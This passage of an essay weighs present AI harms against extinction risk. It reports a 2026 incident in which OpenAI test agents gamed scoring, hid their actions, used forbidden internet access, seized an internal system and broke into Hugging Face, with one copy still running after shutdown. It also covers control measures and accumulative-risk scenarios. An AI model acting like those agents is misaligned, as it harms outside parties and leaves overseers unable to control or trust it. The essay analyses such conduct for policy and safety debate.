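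Work on present harms can also backfire, since an audit may certify bad software. But an agency can check whether fewer people wrongly lost their benefits after the audit, while a safety researcher can't check whether her work prevented an extinction. This is a reason to favor work on present harms even if catastrophe is fairly likely. It isn't decisive, because a government that funded only work with visible results would do little to prevent the next pandemic.

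### The claims of people already harmed

In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues deny that arithmetic should settle the matter: "Ethics is about more than doing the math." They think talk of annihilation makes bias, misinformation and the displacement of creative workers seem trivial. They want a fair transition to a society that relies on AI, in which people living now can lead at least minimally good lives. They also draw on critics who think effective altruism's emphasis on impartiality and maximizing wellbeing conflicts with movements that take the standpoint of oppressed people seriously.

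Their short essay doesn't develop the argument far, but the law contains a familiar version of it. If a factory owner negligently injures a worker, he owes her compensation, even if the money would save more lives at a malaria charity. By the same reasoning, the Australian government owed something to the people it wrongly billed for welfare overpayments, whatever the chance of extinction.

This argument doesn't need catastrophe to be unlikely, but it covers less than the critics want. Only whoever caused an injury owes this kind of debt, so the argument doesn't settle how a foundation that has injured nobody should divide its grants. It also supports repair better than prevention. Nobody can yet claim compensation for a dismissal that will happen in 2035, and people whom software might kill have at least as good a claim to protection from future injury as people whom it might refuse a job.

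People who fear extinction can also appeal to justice. A company that builds a machine with some chance of killing everyone imposes that risk on people who never agreed to it and will see little of the profit. Claims of justice can also give way in an emergency, as when a judge adjourns a compensation hearing because the courthouse is on fire. Whether AI is that kind of emergency again depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it might happen.

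### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes it harder for critics to describe present harms as real and loss of control as hypothetical.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, and according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, it had told them to act like hackers. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they shared discoveries, divided the work and looked for other ways to satisfy the test. Some tried to interfere with the scoring or hide what they had done. About 700 of them took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face, where they extracted files and exposed login credentials.

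*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's disclosures to work out what the company knew and when.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access | Did not shut anything down |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Staff advised that the test need not stop |
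| 5 July | Another alert revealed that agents had taken control of an internal system | Made partial repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 10–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Had not yet connected its own models with the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved | Shut down the research models on 23 July and found a last copy still running on 29 July |

Nguyen and colleagues call this a conventional failure of safeguards, for which the law can hold a company accountable. They see no evidence that the agents were beyond control, and they object to the word "rogue" because it makes a series of management decisions look like the act of a machine. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. Nguyen and colleagues fear that investigators who start from the models' behavior will make OpenAI's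 defense for it. They also report that OpenAI fired three researchers who had warned about its internal processes.

*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) shows how a company can be responsible for what an autonomous system does. Developers train agents to persist at difficult tasks, and OpenAI let the agents in this case choose their own methods. Singh calls this freedom "delegated discretion" because the company gave it to the agents. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, told The Indian Express that companies call a system autonomous when the harm is spectacular, and a mere tool that somebody misused when the harm is mundane. She calls this "responsibility laundering", and it resembles the shell game that Crawford complained of. The charge needs some qualification in OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf said OpenAI had contacted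 his company to take responsibility, as Straight Arrow reports.

Others saw the incident as an early loss of control. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers called it the first real case of something researchers had long worried about. Many called it a "warning shot", as OpenAI later did. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, September 2026) that AI safety researchers mostly see a crisis for alignment. These researchers expect agents to learn to reason covertly, and they expect such incidents to become more common and more damaging. This reading is compatible with the charge of negligence, which explains how the agents got out but not what they did next.

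Swoboda and colleagues examine a more general version of the negligence reading, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as recklessness and greed, which people have good reason to reduce anyway, so there is little need to spend much on takeover scenarios. They answer that if every disaster counts as somebody's failing, the premise is true of all technology and offers no guidance. OpenAI's staff received warnings and misjudged them. To judge better next time, they would need to know which warnings matter, which requires studying how agents misbehave.

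Swoboda and colleagues also discuss the argument that people could simply stop a dangerous system. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He expected them to then turn the computers off. OpenAI's staff noticed this happening in May and again in June, but left the tests running.

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expected the market to encourage good controls. By September 2026 they accepted that companies had adopted fewer basic controls than the pair had expected, and that agents had become better at exploiting weak ones. They believe known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they no longer think control is just a matter of applying old security practices. They think control will keep up with more capable agents only if companies and governments invest in research, usable tools and changes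 to how AI companies run themselves. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

### What the incidents add to the case for extinction risk

The Hugging Face attack does not demonstrate extinction risk. OpenAI had told the agents to hack and had loosened its rules for some of the work, and the immediate damage was limited. The attack fits the first of Bostrom's five steps, because the agents pursued a good score in ways OpenAI did not intend. It partly fits the second, because they acquired access useful for the task. Nothing in it resembles an intelligence explosion. Some agents hid their actions, but no published account describes them preventing a shutdown, and people eventually ended the tests.

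Narayanan and Kapoor also find it reassuring that the agents were still trying to do their assigned tasks and showed little sign of lasting goals of their own. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because Bostrom's pi machine is also just doing a task it was given. The more important difference is that OpenAI's agents had far less power than his machine.

Some failures of AI agents have little to do with extinction. The Indian Express' *AI’s real danger is not the future* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gave a faulty command while clearing out temporary files for a project to preserve old inscriptions in Bengaluru. It deleted files for four minutes before it detected the problem, and then its own safety system twice blocked its attempt to stop. The project lost about 15 percent of its records, including photographs of temples and inscribed stones. This present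 harm came from a mistake in a routine job and isn't evidence about whether a capable machine would turn on people.

The Hugging Face attack makes El Louadi's distinction between observable and speculative risks less clear. It harmed a real company, and it also resembled what people who fear extinction had predicted for systems much weaker than a superintelligence. The distinction was already questionable, because he counts existing alignment problems as observable and superintelligent misalignment as speculative, although the people he criticizes expect the second to develop from the first.

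Where the categories overlap, one law can address both concerns. A company that has to pay for whatever its agents break has a reason to guard against both deleted archives and larger escapes. But the law has to address what went wrong. Straight Arrow reports that in July two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. OpenAI already had that ability, as its later pauses confirmed, but did not use it for weeks. Most of the harms in the five books also fall outside the overlap, because they don't involve runaway agents.

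### Harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, joins the two concerns more completely. She is a philosopher, and she thinks the usual separation of social risks from existential ones is a mistake. She contrasts two hypotheses:

- Decisive risk: an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, causes extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover.
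- Accumulative risk: many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger brings about a permanent collapse.

Her example of the second is a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the perfect storm MISTER, after the initials of its ingredients. In outline it runs as follows:

1. Manipulation by AI assistants and faked evidence makes rational public debate nearly impossible.
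2. Insecurity grows as criminals get into household devices and AI helps small laboratories to make deadlier pathogens.
3. Surveillance spreads from authoritarian states to democracies, and trust in institutions erodes.
4. Economic destabilization follows as automation eliminates nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025.
5. Rights infringements become routine, and people censor themselves.
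6. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, distrust prevents a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The arithmetic behind such a scenario is sound. Suppose a country recovers from a blackout unless its repair crews, banks and news services all fail at once, and each independently has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. All three fail in one blackout in a million. If years of smaller damage raise each chance to 1 in 10, all three fail in one blackout in a thousand. A tenfold increase in each service's chance of failing therefore makes the disaster a thousand times as likely.

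Such a disaster might not be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without anything like human extinction. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to Covid-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains almost everywhere. The pandemic shows how quickly a shock can spread, but it doesn't show that people can't recover from one. Kasirzadeh calls irreversible collapse a real possibility in her scenario without explaining what would keep the survivors from rebuilding.

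She also considers the objection that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. She thinks this complexity makes her account more realistic. She proposes that regulators in each sector watch for danger signs and share them, as financial regulators do, alongside central oversight of the most advanced systems. She admits that accumulative risk is harder to model mathematically than a single catastrophe. Her account therefore can't supply the number missing from the cost comparison, but it gives a reason to think that some spending on present harms also lowers the risk of extinction.

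*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes people slowly losing influence over the economy, culture and government as machines replace them. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička criticizes both this account and Kasirzadeh's as too technologically deterministic, the same charge Crawford made against theorists of superintelligence. He argues that both describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, and that both include only feedback that makes the danger worse. The voters who passed measures against data centers in November 2026 are an example of the opposition he thinks is missing.

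He overstates the point about feedback. Kasirzadeh's diagram of a gradual collapse allows for temporary recoveries, and she discusses the threshold at which stabilizing feedback stops working. But politics mostly fails in her account. Citizens who resist surveillance are surveilled more, and companies block the taxes that would pay for a basic income.

Jedlička doesn't assume that opposition would make the future safer. He uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval caused by people's expectations of superhuman AI. It could happen before any such machine exists, or even if none ever does, much as a bank can fail because its depositors expect it to. If he is right, extinction warnings could cause some of the disruption that Kasirzadeh fears, or provoke the resistance that prevents it.

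Other researchers have used the idea of accumulation to argue that present harms belong in AI safety. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) argues that falling shared prosperity and impaired learning may look like short-term problems but could set off a chain of events leading to catastrophe. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) make a more modest case in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*. They imagine a person who keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and acceptable, but over many conversations the chatbot may make it harder for the person to consider any other explanation. Li and colleagues think safety researchers underestimate such harms because they are hard to picture, measure and trace to one cause.

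Li and colleagues don't rank these slow harms above existential threats. They ask for sustained attention to both, so their version of the attention claim doesn't need catastrophe to be unlikely. They give reasons why people might overlook slow harms, but no evidence of how researchers divide their time. They also say that research on social media doesn't prove that chatbots have the same effects.

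Kasirzadeh's way of joining the concerns gives low priority to the harms suffered by many of the people in the five books. If present harms matter because they could help bring down civilization, attacks on power grids rank first and unfair dismissals rank near the bottom. She accepts that not all social risks have existential implications, and Sarah Wysocki's dismissal almost certainly had none. On the justice argument, the school district still owed Wysocki an explanation of her score.
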